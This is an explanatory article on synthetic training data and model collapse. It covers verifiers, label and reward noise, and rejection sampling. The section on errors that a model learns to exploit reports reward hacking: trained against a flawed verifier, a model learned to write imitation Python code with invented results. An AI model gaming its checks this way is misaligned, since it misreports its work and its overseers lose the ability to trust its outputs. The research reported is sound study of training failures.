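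A single model was best at first, because it trained on all the data rather than a share of it, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity. Groups of 16 started badly and improved with time, and in a 20-round test of OPT-125m the best number of models kept rising. The benefit of having several models was larger with a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, and it persisted when 10% of the training text in each round came from the original articles.

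Hodel and West suggest that different models can correct one another's errors. The shuffled dataset would then be similar to a vote, which also fails if all the models make the same mistake. But each of the 16 models also trained on only one-sixteenth as much text per round, so they may have deteriorated more slowly partly because they trained on less synthetic text.

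## How good a filter has to be

A filter can only choose among outputs that a model has produced, so it may seem unable to add anything. The *data-processing inequality* from information theory is an exact version of this objection.

The inequality concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much Y reveals about X. If a program computes Z from D and has no other access to X, then

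I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Suppose half of a company's support tickets are about billing and half are technical, so a ticket's true category carries one bit of information. Labels that are right 90% of the time carry 0.53 bits about the true category. If a second model copies the labels and gets one in ten wrong at random, 82% of the copies are right, and they carry only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, but no model that sees only the labels can provide more information about the true category than that.

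*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the inequality to training loops. If each model learns only from the previous model's outputs, it can't have more information about the task than the previous model had. In practice it has less, because samples are finite and training is imperfect. The paper therefore treats model collapse as the predictable result of a loop with no outside input.

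*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset can determine an unknown quantity. If a hospital generates 100,000 artificial patient records from 200 real ones, the artificial records can't determine a drug's effect more precisely than the real ones. An analyst who treated them as 100,000 separate patients would be far too confident in the result.

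### What a verifier adds

A verifier usually violates the condition that no other information about X enters the process. Suppose a program guesses each ticket's category from the customer's payment record. The program is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the labelling model's. The label and the guess together carry 0.74 bits of information about the category, 0.21 more than the label alone.

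Li and colleagues give the general limit. If Z is the current model, Z′ the next one and S the verifier's signal, then

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z).

The last term is the information about the task that the verifier's signal adds to what the model already contains. It is zero if the verifier has no knowledge that the model lacks. But a large value doesn't guarantee an improvement. A verifier that always gives the wrong verdict is as informative as one that is always right, but a filter that followed its verdicts would keep the bad outputs and discard the good ones.

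The verifier also has to stay independent of the loop. Li and colleagues trained a model to infer what a user wanted and judge whether an answer provided it. When they repeatedly retrained the model on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer answers each time until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

A model that filters its own outputs adds no outside information, so it can't correct a mistake it makes consistently. It may still produce better training data, because the data processing inequality limits the information in the model, not the quality of any single output. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, a vote among many attempts will nearly always be right. A new model trained on the winning answers could then reach those answers in one attempt instead of many.

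*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that the inequality does not account for limits on computing power. The rules of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off, may fit in a few lines and determine everything that happens on the grid. A learner with limited computing power may still learn more from a simulation than from the rules, because in the simulation it can observe "gliders", shapes that travel across the grid. The simulation adds no information in the formal sense, but it makes some of the information already in the rules easier to learn.

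Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could pick out its own best answers in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They used 200,000 examples to train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. These are five numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. An answer counted as right if its total error was below 1%.

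When the model chose the most probable token at each step, its answer was right 20.2% of the time. The researchers also used beam search to produce 50 candidates for each matrix. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2%. The model often produced a right answer without ranking it first, so a verifier with access to the true eigenvalues could triple the share of right answers.

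### The breakdown point

Filters are rarely perfect, so Feng and colleagues also calculated how many mistakes one can make and still be useful. In their theory, a generator gives each example one of two labels and gets a share p of them wrong. The filter keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. A new classifier then learns from the labels that remain.

With unlimited data, the new classifier matches the best possible one whenever p is below

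p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If p is above p*, it learns the exact opposite of the right rule. This value is the *breakdown point*.

The condition means that the right survivors must outnumber the wrong ones. A share (1 − p)φ of all examples is right and survives the filter, while a share pψ is wrong and survives. The first share is larger when

(1 − p)φ > pψ, or φ > p(φ + ψ), or p < φ/(φ + ψ),

and φ/(φ + ψ) is another way to write p*. The table applies this to a generator that gets 600 of 1,000 labels wrong, with two filters that both keep 90% of the right ones:

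| | Filter keeps 20% of wrong labels | Filter keeps 70% of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels kept | 360 | 360 |
| Wrong labels kept | 120 | 420 |
| Total kept | 480 | 780 |
| Share of survivors that are right | 75% | 46% |
| Breakdown point | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Result of training | works | fails |

The worse filter raises the share of right labels only from 40% to 46%. With this generator, a filter that keeps 90% of the right labels has to keep fewer than 60% of the wrong ones to get that share above 50%.

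A bare majority is enough because training fits a single rule to as many labels as possible instead of memorising each one, so it works like a vote with an unlimited number of voters. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters in this theory, so a filter that keeps 1% of the right labels and 0.1% of the wrong ones has the same breakdown point, 0.91, as one that keeps 100% and 10%. With limited data, though, the first filter might leave too few examples to learn from.

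### Why real thresholds are less sharp

Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 50%. The company in the first section had labels that were 90% right, so in theory it could train on all of them and get a perfect classifier. In practice, a new model would learn to put tickets about devices that would not charge under "billing", because the generator had labeled all 40 of them that way.

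The theorem doesn't cover this case. It assumes that any two examples of the same class are about equally similar, so no recognisable group, such as the charging tickets, can have its own error rate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* similarly objects that treating synthetic data as labels with random noise ignores how a real generator's errors depend on its input. A developer who can identify such groups should therefore compare right and wrong survivors within each group.

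The theory also assumes a linear classifier, two equally common labels, and a filter that decides on each example independently. Having only two labels makes failure especially severe, because all wrong labels for a given example are identical. If an answer can be any number, the wrong answers may be scattered, so the right one may be the most common even without a majority.

The threshold is also less sharp when data is limited. Feng and colleagues simulated the two-label task with filters of different quality. A perfect filter gave the same results as real data. With a filter whose dividing line was 15 degrees off, the new classifier performed best at about 10,000 examples and got worse with more. In a small dataset, random error outweighs the filter's errors, but adding data reduces only the random error.

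A filter also works less well when it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose that a generator and a verifier each get 10% of two-label questions wrong, and that the filter keeps a label when they agree. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the surviving labels are wrong. If half of the verifier's mistakes fall on questions that the generator also got wrong, both are right on 85% and both are wrong on 5%, so about 5.6% of the surviving labels are wrong, even though the verifier is just as accurate.

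### Training on filtered answers

Feng and colleagues next trained transformers from scratch on the generator's eigenvalue predictions. A transformer trained on ten million unchecked predictions was less accurate than the generator, even though it had 50 times as many training examples. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong predictions, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that kept all the right predictions and let through a fixed share of the wrong ones. With ten million examples, the new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65. They describe this threshold as close to the generator's error rate, but by their own figures that rate was about 80%. At p* = 0.65, only about a third of the predictions that passed the verifier would have been right, so the new model overtook the generator even though most of its training examples were wrong. Many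 of the wrong predictions were probably close to right, since 67% of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth.

A filter that lets some errors through can produce better training data than one that removes every wrong prediction. In a further test, which allowed errors of up to 2%, Feng and colleagues trained new models on a million examples each. The model trained on unchecked predictions was right 60.5% of the time. Discarding wrong predictions raised this to 72.1%, and using the best of 50 candidates for each matrix raised it to 84.0%, even though none of the candidates was right for nearly 10% of matrices. The best-of-50 method probably worked better because it kept difficult matrices that the other filter removed.

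Fine-tuning on the same best-of-50 data lowered a stronger transformer's accuracy from 93% to 87.3%. Whether filtered data is good enough therefore depends on the model that will be trained on it.

### A stronger model can be a poor filter

Feng and colleagues tested filtering on news summaries, which have no single right answer. Their data was 307,000 English news articles with summaries written by professionals. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on one-eighth of the articles and had it summarise all of them. They then compared three ways of choosing which of the model's summaries to train on, as well as choosing at random.

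One filter kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Another kept those with the lowest perplexity under Llama-3, a newer model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the full set of professional summaries. The last kept those with the lowest perplexity under the generator itself.

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but as a filter it did about as well as random selection. It had also learned from a far larger number of professional summaries, so its poor result can't be due to a lack of outside information. Low perplexity under Llama-3 may only mean that a summary resembled what Llama-3 would have written.

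A model trained on summaries that the generator itself had selected outperformed the generator. The generator had summarised many articles outside its own training set, and those articles added new information, so the result is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Feng and colleagues suggest that the filter favoured articles that were easy to learn from. In the eigenvalue test, the model instead chose among answers for the same matrix, and its choices were no better than its single most likely answer.

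The filter that used the professional summaries worked best. A model trained on the top eighth of the AI-written summaries scored higher than one trained on all the professional ones. But this filter needed a professional summary of every article, so the result doesn't mean that a developer could have done without them. The final test also counted words shared with professional summaries, which gave an advantage to a filter that selected for that overlap.

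The researchers adapted p* to this task by scoring each summary between 0 and 1 instead of marking it right or wrong. Filters with a higher p* generally trained better models, both in this task and in the eigenvalue test. A developer can estimate p* from a sample with known answers before training a model, which is more reliable than assuming the strongest available model will be the best filter.

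### When every round uses the same filter

Feng and colleagues tested a single round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses a loop in which each model learns only from the filtered outputs of the one before. The theory uses linear regression, and the verifier has its own estimate of the right weights. It doesn't reveal this estimate, and only accepts or rejects examples based on how close their answers are to the estimate's predictions.

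This filter removes examples far from the verifier's estimate. This reduces the variance caused by chance errors in the first model's data, but it also pulls the next model towards the estimate, which adds a systematic error if the estimate is wrong. A round of filtering helps if the random error it removes is larger than the systematic error it adds.

Over many rounds, the pull determines the result. Suppose that the right value is 10, the first model's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate. The table shows the models' estimates with unlimited data in every round:

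| Round | Verifier's estimate is 10.2 | Verifier's estimate is 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 10.60 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 10.40 | 10.10 |
| 3 | 10.30 | 9.95 |
| 4 | 10.25 | 9.88 |
| 5 | 10.23 | 9.84 |
| Eventually | 10.20 | 9.80 |

When the verifier's estimate is 10.2, the error falls steadily and levels off at 0.2. When the estimate is 9.8, the error falls to 0.05 in the third round and then rises to 0.2, so the developer should have stopped after three rounds. Both loops still end closer to the truth than they began. If the estimate were 12, the loop would end with twice the original error.

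With a stricter filter, the loop reaches the verifier's estimate sooner, but it still ends there. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited data needs several rounds, because each round removes only part of the first model's error.

When every round has the same limited number of examples, each round also adds new random error. A perfect verifier that halves the distance to the truth divides the squared error by four before the next round adds its own. The total squared error settles at about 1.33 times the amount from one round. In the calculation for strong model collapse, replacing half of each dataset with fresh real data had the same effect.

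*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to provide this kind of pull. The network gets its outside information from examples that a person or program has already labelled as good or bad. Han and colleagues say that their method removes the error even if the sample size stays constant, but their theorem assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks to zero, which normally requires growing samples. With a constant sample size, a steady pull can limit the error but can't remove it.

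### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained an image generator on only 500 real digits. The verifier was a separate network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each round, the verifier rated the new images, and the generator trained on the 10% of each digit rated most real. Selecting each digit separately kept the easiest digits from dominating the dataset.

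After 40 rounds, the best generator had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 21.17. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. A generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. Without a filter, quality fell sharply.

The strongest verifier had trained on those same 60,000 real digits, and its decisions about which images to keep passed some of what it had learned to the generator. The experiment therefore did not turn 500 images into the equivalent of 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, the improvement stopped earlier, and some loops got worse. Even the strongest verifier rejected too many of the digit styles that were hard for the generator to draw, which the researchers give as one reason progress stopped.

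They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human ones. With this filter, scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without it, they moved up and down around the starting score, with no clear decline.

### A stricter filter is not always better

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, examined how strict a filter should be. Their verifier compares each generated answer with the right one and accepts it if it falls within a chosen distance. A small distance does not always give the best results, and neither does a generator that adds as little random noise as possible.

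Suppose that the right answer is 10, the generator's estimate is 11, and the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 11. The table shows what happens to 100 answers when the generator adds different amounts of noise, measured by the standard deviation:

| Noise | Answers accepted | Expected average of accepted answers | Typical error of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 34 | 10.08 | 0.13 |
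| 20 | 4 | 10.00 | 0.29 |

With very little noise, all the answers are close to 11, so the filter has no better answers to accept. More noise produces answers on both sides of 10, and the errors in the accepted answers nearly cancel out. With too much noise, the filter accepts so few answers that their average is unreliable. Sheen and Zhou find the same pattern in linear regression, where a moderate amount of noise gives the lowest error.

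How strict the filter should be depends on how much of the model the developer updates. Developers often save computing power by changing only some parameters and freezing the rest. Errors in the frozen parameters then act as extra noise in the training data. A stricter filter leaves this noise in place and reduces the number of examples available to average it out. So as the filter becomes stricter, the model's error can fall at first and then rise.

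This rise doesn't occur when the developer updates every parameter and enough examples still pass the filter. If the limit is also small compared with the generator's noise, each round shrinks the first model's error by a constant factor. This progress would eventually stop if the verifier's own estimate were wrong, but Sheen and Zhou's verifier has no such error.

### Filters built from a narrow sample

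A filter that accepts only good examples can still harm the dataset by rejecting good examples of an unfamiliar kind. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that compare synthetic data with a small collection of real data. A hospital that can't share patient records, for instance, might judge synthetic scans by how closely they resemble its own patients' scans. It would then tend to reject accurate scans of conditions its patients rarely have.

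Qiao and colleagues proved that a filter that keeps the examples closest to a preferred point can cause collapse even when the loop keeps all earlier data. In their theory, the average of the data moves to that point and the variance shrinks to zero. Kazdan and colleagues had calculated that without a filter, accumulation preserves nearly all of the variance when samples are large.

A filter can remove variety even when the point it prefers is correct. Suppose it keeps the quarter of samples from a bell curve that are closest to the true average. Every kept sample is realistic, but almost all the variety is gone. If each round adds a set of filtered samples as large as the original dataset, the variance falls to about 10% of its original value after ten rounds and about 1% after 100. Keeping all the original data doesn't prevent this, because it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the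 total.

Qiao and colleagues tested real filters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They began with a diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs, then divided those photographs unevenly among ten simulated institutions as reference collections. In each round, the filter chose a quarter of the generated images to add to the data, and the next model trained on a random sample of the accumulated data.

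After ten rounds, random selection had an FID of 106 (lower is better), and two of three standard filters did worse. Choosing the images closest to the average reference photograph gave 116, and matching the variation among the reference photographs gave 115. The third filter, which grouped the generated images and chose the most typical one from each group, did slightly better than random selection, at 102. When the reference collection contained only aeroplanes, aeroplanes quickly took over the training data.

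The filters did better than random selection when each institution's reference photographs covered all ten kinds evenly. On photographs of faces, all three filters beat random selection even when the collections were uneven, with FIDs of 87 to 92 compared with 96. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a narrow collection represents them fairly well.

Qiao and colleagues also combined the institutions' references without exchanging the original photographs. One method averaged the ten collections, and the other used every institution's reference to score each image. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the FID to 85 and 71. But the combined reference can only cover what the participating institutions have, and Qiao and colleagues warn that a biased majority could impose its bias on all of them.

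## Learning the right answer from noisy data

A model can be more accurate than its training data even if nobody filters the data. Suppose a generator labels 1,000 almost identical support tickets, all about billing, and gets a random 300 wrong. A new model that can't tell these tickets apart learns from the 700 correct labels that "billing" is the most likely answer for every ticket. If it always gives its most likely answer, it gets all 1,000 right. It doesn't learn to reproduce the errors because they follow no pattern.

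### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much data this takes. In their theory, every example has a yes-or-no label, and chance flips each label with probability η, whatever the example is. The learner has a list of possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share d of all cases disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. This happens at a rate of

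d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

For the correct rule, d is zero and the rate is η. Noise therefore shrinks the gap between the correct rule and a wrong one by a factor of 1 − 2η. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the data needed grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². The table compares the correct rule with one that is wrong on 20% of cases:

| Share of labels flipped (η) | Labels the correct rule disagrees with | Labels the wrong rule disagrees with | Data needed, as a multiple |
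|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 30% | 38% | 6 |
| 45% | 45% | 47% | 100 |

The multiple is only a guide, because with perfect labels a single counterexample is enough to rule out a wrong rule. At η = 50% the labels contain no information, so no amount of data helps. The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, since the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of it.

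With more than two possible labels, the right one can be the most common without being a majority, and that can be enough for a model to learn it. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that with K classes and unlimited data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K and the errors are spread evenly across the other classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. If 89% of the labels are wrong, the right label still appears 11% of the time, while each wrong one appears about 9.9% of the time.

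Uneven noise can make the learner choose the wrong rule well before that. Angluin and Laird give an example that also works with support tickets. Suppose all the tickets are technical and a tenth of them mention a charger. The generator mislabels 60% of the charger tickets and 48% of the others, so fewer than half of all labels are wrong. The correct rule, "always technical", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule "billing if the ticket mentions a charger, otherwise technical" disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner picks it, and adding more labels makes that choice more certain.

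### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much random label error image classifiers could tolerate. They kept all the correctly labelled images and added others with random labels. When they added 100 random labels for every clean one to MNIST's handwritten digits, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10 by chance. A neural network trained on this data still recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, another network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one.

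The network needed more data when the labels were noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The full datasets therefore had about 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold difference. The right label's lead over each wrong label fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so the square law predicts a 21-fold difference.

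The researchers also made some false labels more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common false label was about as frequent as the right one. In all these tests, however, the errors depended at most on which digit an image showed, not on how the digit was drawn, so the tests don't cover a generator that mislabels every seven written with a crossbar.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

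*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but only at a low *temperature*.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable output. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 40% of players would find the best move in a position, while the other 60% would split evenly among six blunders. A model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. Close to zero, it always plays the most popular move,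 as if all the players had voted.

At a temperature of 1 there is no such gain. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator then can't beat its best teacher, because its results are the average of all its teachers' results. (The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied any given example.)

The gain also disappears if the teachers make the same mistake. If the 60% all play the same blunder, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of the best move from 40% to 31%. Shared habits may be why the third model never got past 1500. In common positions, players' moves varied less in its data than in the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one.

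### Learning from a weaker model

A strong model may also learn from the labels of a single weaker one, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Zhang and colleagues regard this as part of the same phenomenon, although the labels come from one model instead of many players. The strong model can outperform the weak one where the weak model's errors look random, or where the strong model had already learned the right answer in earlier training. However, a stronger model is also better at learning the weak model's systematic errors.

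Later work suggests that errors act like random noise if the student can't predict them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. He then measured the probability a model gave the right solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that simply copied the frequencies in the data would give the right solution 50%.

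In a model with 474 million parameters, the share was 54.9% when the wrong solution was chosen at random and 54.8% when it was chosen by a fixed formula too complicated for the model to learn. The share fell to 43.4% when the choice depended on a single visible digit, which the model could learn. Krestnikov cautions that this drop may partly reflect lower confidence in the right solution, and even then the right solution was more likely than the particular wrong one in the data.

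### Noisy rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to each question and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The noise here comes from a verifier that rewards some wrong answers or rejects some right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that for random errors the direction of learning depends on

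J = (share of right answers rewarded) − (share of wrong answers rewarded).

The model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. If each reward is flipped at random with probability η, J equals 1 − 2η, the same factor as for noisy labels.

This condition is easier to meet than the breakdown point. If a generator is wrong 60% of the time, a filter that keeps 90% of right labels and 70% of wrong ones is too weak. But the same filter has a J of 0.2 when used as a source of rewards, so in theory the model still improves, because each round of training raises the share of right answers going into the next.

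The theory also predicts that noise slows learning without changing the final result, but in practice training stops after a limited time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models scored 14.6 to 16.0 on programming tasks, compared with 20.8 with perfect rewards. False acceptances did more damage than false rejections.

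*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, even with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Without noise, it reached 76%. This seemed to show that models could tolerate a lot of noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on only 30% of questions. The value of J can't explain that collapse.

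The effect of noise also depends on which rewards flip together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Flipping the rewards for every answer to 20% of the questions lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty allows for a larger loss. At 30%, the score fell by about two points. Flipping the rewards for 10% of answers individually lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping them for all answers to 10% of the questions lowered it only to 0.891.

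One likely reason is that training compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If all eight answers are right, they earn equal rewards and the model doesn't change. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, but flipping one makes a right answer look much worse than the rest.

### Two early claims that researchers revised

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had the ability. They attribute the gain to clipping, which limits the size of updates and can strengthen a model's existing habits.

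Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that it could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that much of the apparent improvement came from getting used to the prompt format. Random rewards eventually made the Llama model worse.

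Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reported on training OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction came with the tokens. The paper suggests that the instruction brings out a skill the model already has, and that some random updates happen to strengthen it.

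The other claim was that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were right. They removed 16.4% of the dataset and trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model then scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct answers, and no better than with a reward for format alone.

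Those wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the rewards reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. Corrections designed for random noise didn't help. Using random numbers as the answer key was even worse, and left the model below its starting point. With this key, right answers almost never earn a reward but wrong ones occasionally do, which makes J slightly negative.

### Errors that a model learns to exploit

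A systematic error that affects 1% of examples in an ordinary dataset still affects 1% when training ends, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own examples, so that share can grow. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) showed this on sums of decimal numbers by adding errors to a perfect verifier.

Moderate random noise delayed learning but barely affected the final result. A verifier that rejected right answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. A verifier that accepted any answer close to the right one did lasting damage. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so its feedback gave the model little to learn from.

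When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier. The model had rarely used "python" at first, so a developer who measured the verifier's error rate before training would have found almost no errors.

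### One wrong date in every document

In the regression formula for strong model collapse, more data shrank the random error but left the systematic error unchanged. A model that learns facts from text doesn't average numbers, but it has a similar limit. It can learn the right answer only if that answer is more common in the data than any single wrong one.

Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 history documents, each of which dates the same 20 events, including a treaty signed in 1854. A new model learns from the documents and gives its most likely answer. Random wrong years are spread over 50 possibilities:

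| Errors in the documents | Documents with 1854 | Documents with the most common wrong year | New model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misdates one event, chosen at random, by a random amount | about 950 | about 4 | 1854 |
| 600 give the treaty a random wrong year | 400 | about 20 | 1854 |
| 600 date the treaty to 1845 | 400 | 600 | 1845 |
| All 1,000 date the treaty to 1845 | 0 | 1,000 | 1845 |

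The first and last generators both misdate one event in every document, so both have a 5% error rate. The new model corrects all of the first generator's errors but none of the last generator's. If it were trained on a million documents, it would give the same answers with more confidence.

A better training method can't fix the last case if the documents are the only evidence. If the treaty had been signed in 1845, an accurate generator could have written the same documents. A learner that sees only the documents can't tell which history is true, so it can't give the right year in both cases.

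Krestnikov's experiments agree with this. In one, Krestnikov replaced every name in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, such as Japan for France. The models showed no preference for the true versions. In arithmetic, when a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These were small models, and they slightly preferred the correct solutions over those from one false rule that corrupted only the first step of a calculation.

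Other facts in the documents might expose the mistake, such as the fact that the treaty ended a war that began in 1853. But a model that learns to reproduce the documents can learn both dates without comparing them.

Adding documents from a second generator, which gives the right year for the treaty 95% of the time and otherwise errs at random, would help only if there were many of them. A thousand would contain about 950 mentions of the right year, 1854, which is still fewer than the 1,000 mentions of 1845. A developer who knows which source to trust needs only one document with the right year.

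## Training data that a program can check

Filtering is most favourable for the many problems in mathematics and programming where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. By contrast, no program could have detected that the treaty date was wrong from those documents alone.

### Sampling, checking and training

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect problems that come with a check. A mathematics problem needs a known final answer, and a programming task needs tests, which are sample inputs with the outputs a correct program should give.
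2. Have a model write many answers to each problem, including its reasoning.
3. Run the check on every answer and discard those that fail. Developers call this *rejection sampling*.
4. Train a model on the surviving answers, then return to step 2 with the new model.

STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, was an early version for questions with known answers.

Answers that pass a check come disproportionately from easy problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed 10,000 sampled answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On average, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem on 27% of its attempts. If a developer took 100 of its answers to each problem, a perfect check would keep about 3,500 of the 12,800 answers. But the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, so nearly all the answers kept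 would be solutions to the other 84.

A second model may not fill the gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B both solved the same 38 problems less than 5% of the time.

### DeepSeek's millions of answers

The best-documented large example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained this model by reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked each one by comparing its final result with the known answer or running its code against tests. Each training step used 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

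On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7%.

Reinforcement learning also uses the answers that fail. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If only one answer to a question is right, it gets a value of about 3.9. If 15 answers to another question are right, each gets about 0.26, which also adds up to 3.9. The two questions therefore have equal weight, whereas rejection sampling would keep one answer to the first and 15 to the second.

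DeepSeek then built a more polished model, R1. Its initial training data included R1-Zero outputs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the company filtered these outputs and human annotators corrected them. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that roughly three-quarters were reasoning problems and the rest general requests. It also describes Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as following DeepSeek's recipe.

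DeepSeek also used this dataset to train smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these did better than small models the company trained directly by reinforcement learning. Other groups copied the approach. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several datasets that pair mathematics or coding problems with validated R1 solutions. The smaller models learned from a much stronger one, so their success doesn't show that a model can surpass the model that generated its training data. R1-Zero is better evidence, because it improved by training on its own answers.

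### How long the improvement lasts

R1-Zero's score jumped at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. The earlier length limit, rather than the quality of the check, was therefore part of what had been holding the model back.

Another limit is the supply of suitable problems, because a question teaches the model nothing when all its answers earn equal rewards. For a question that the model solves with probability p, this happens to all 16 answers with probability

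p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

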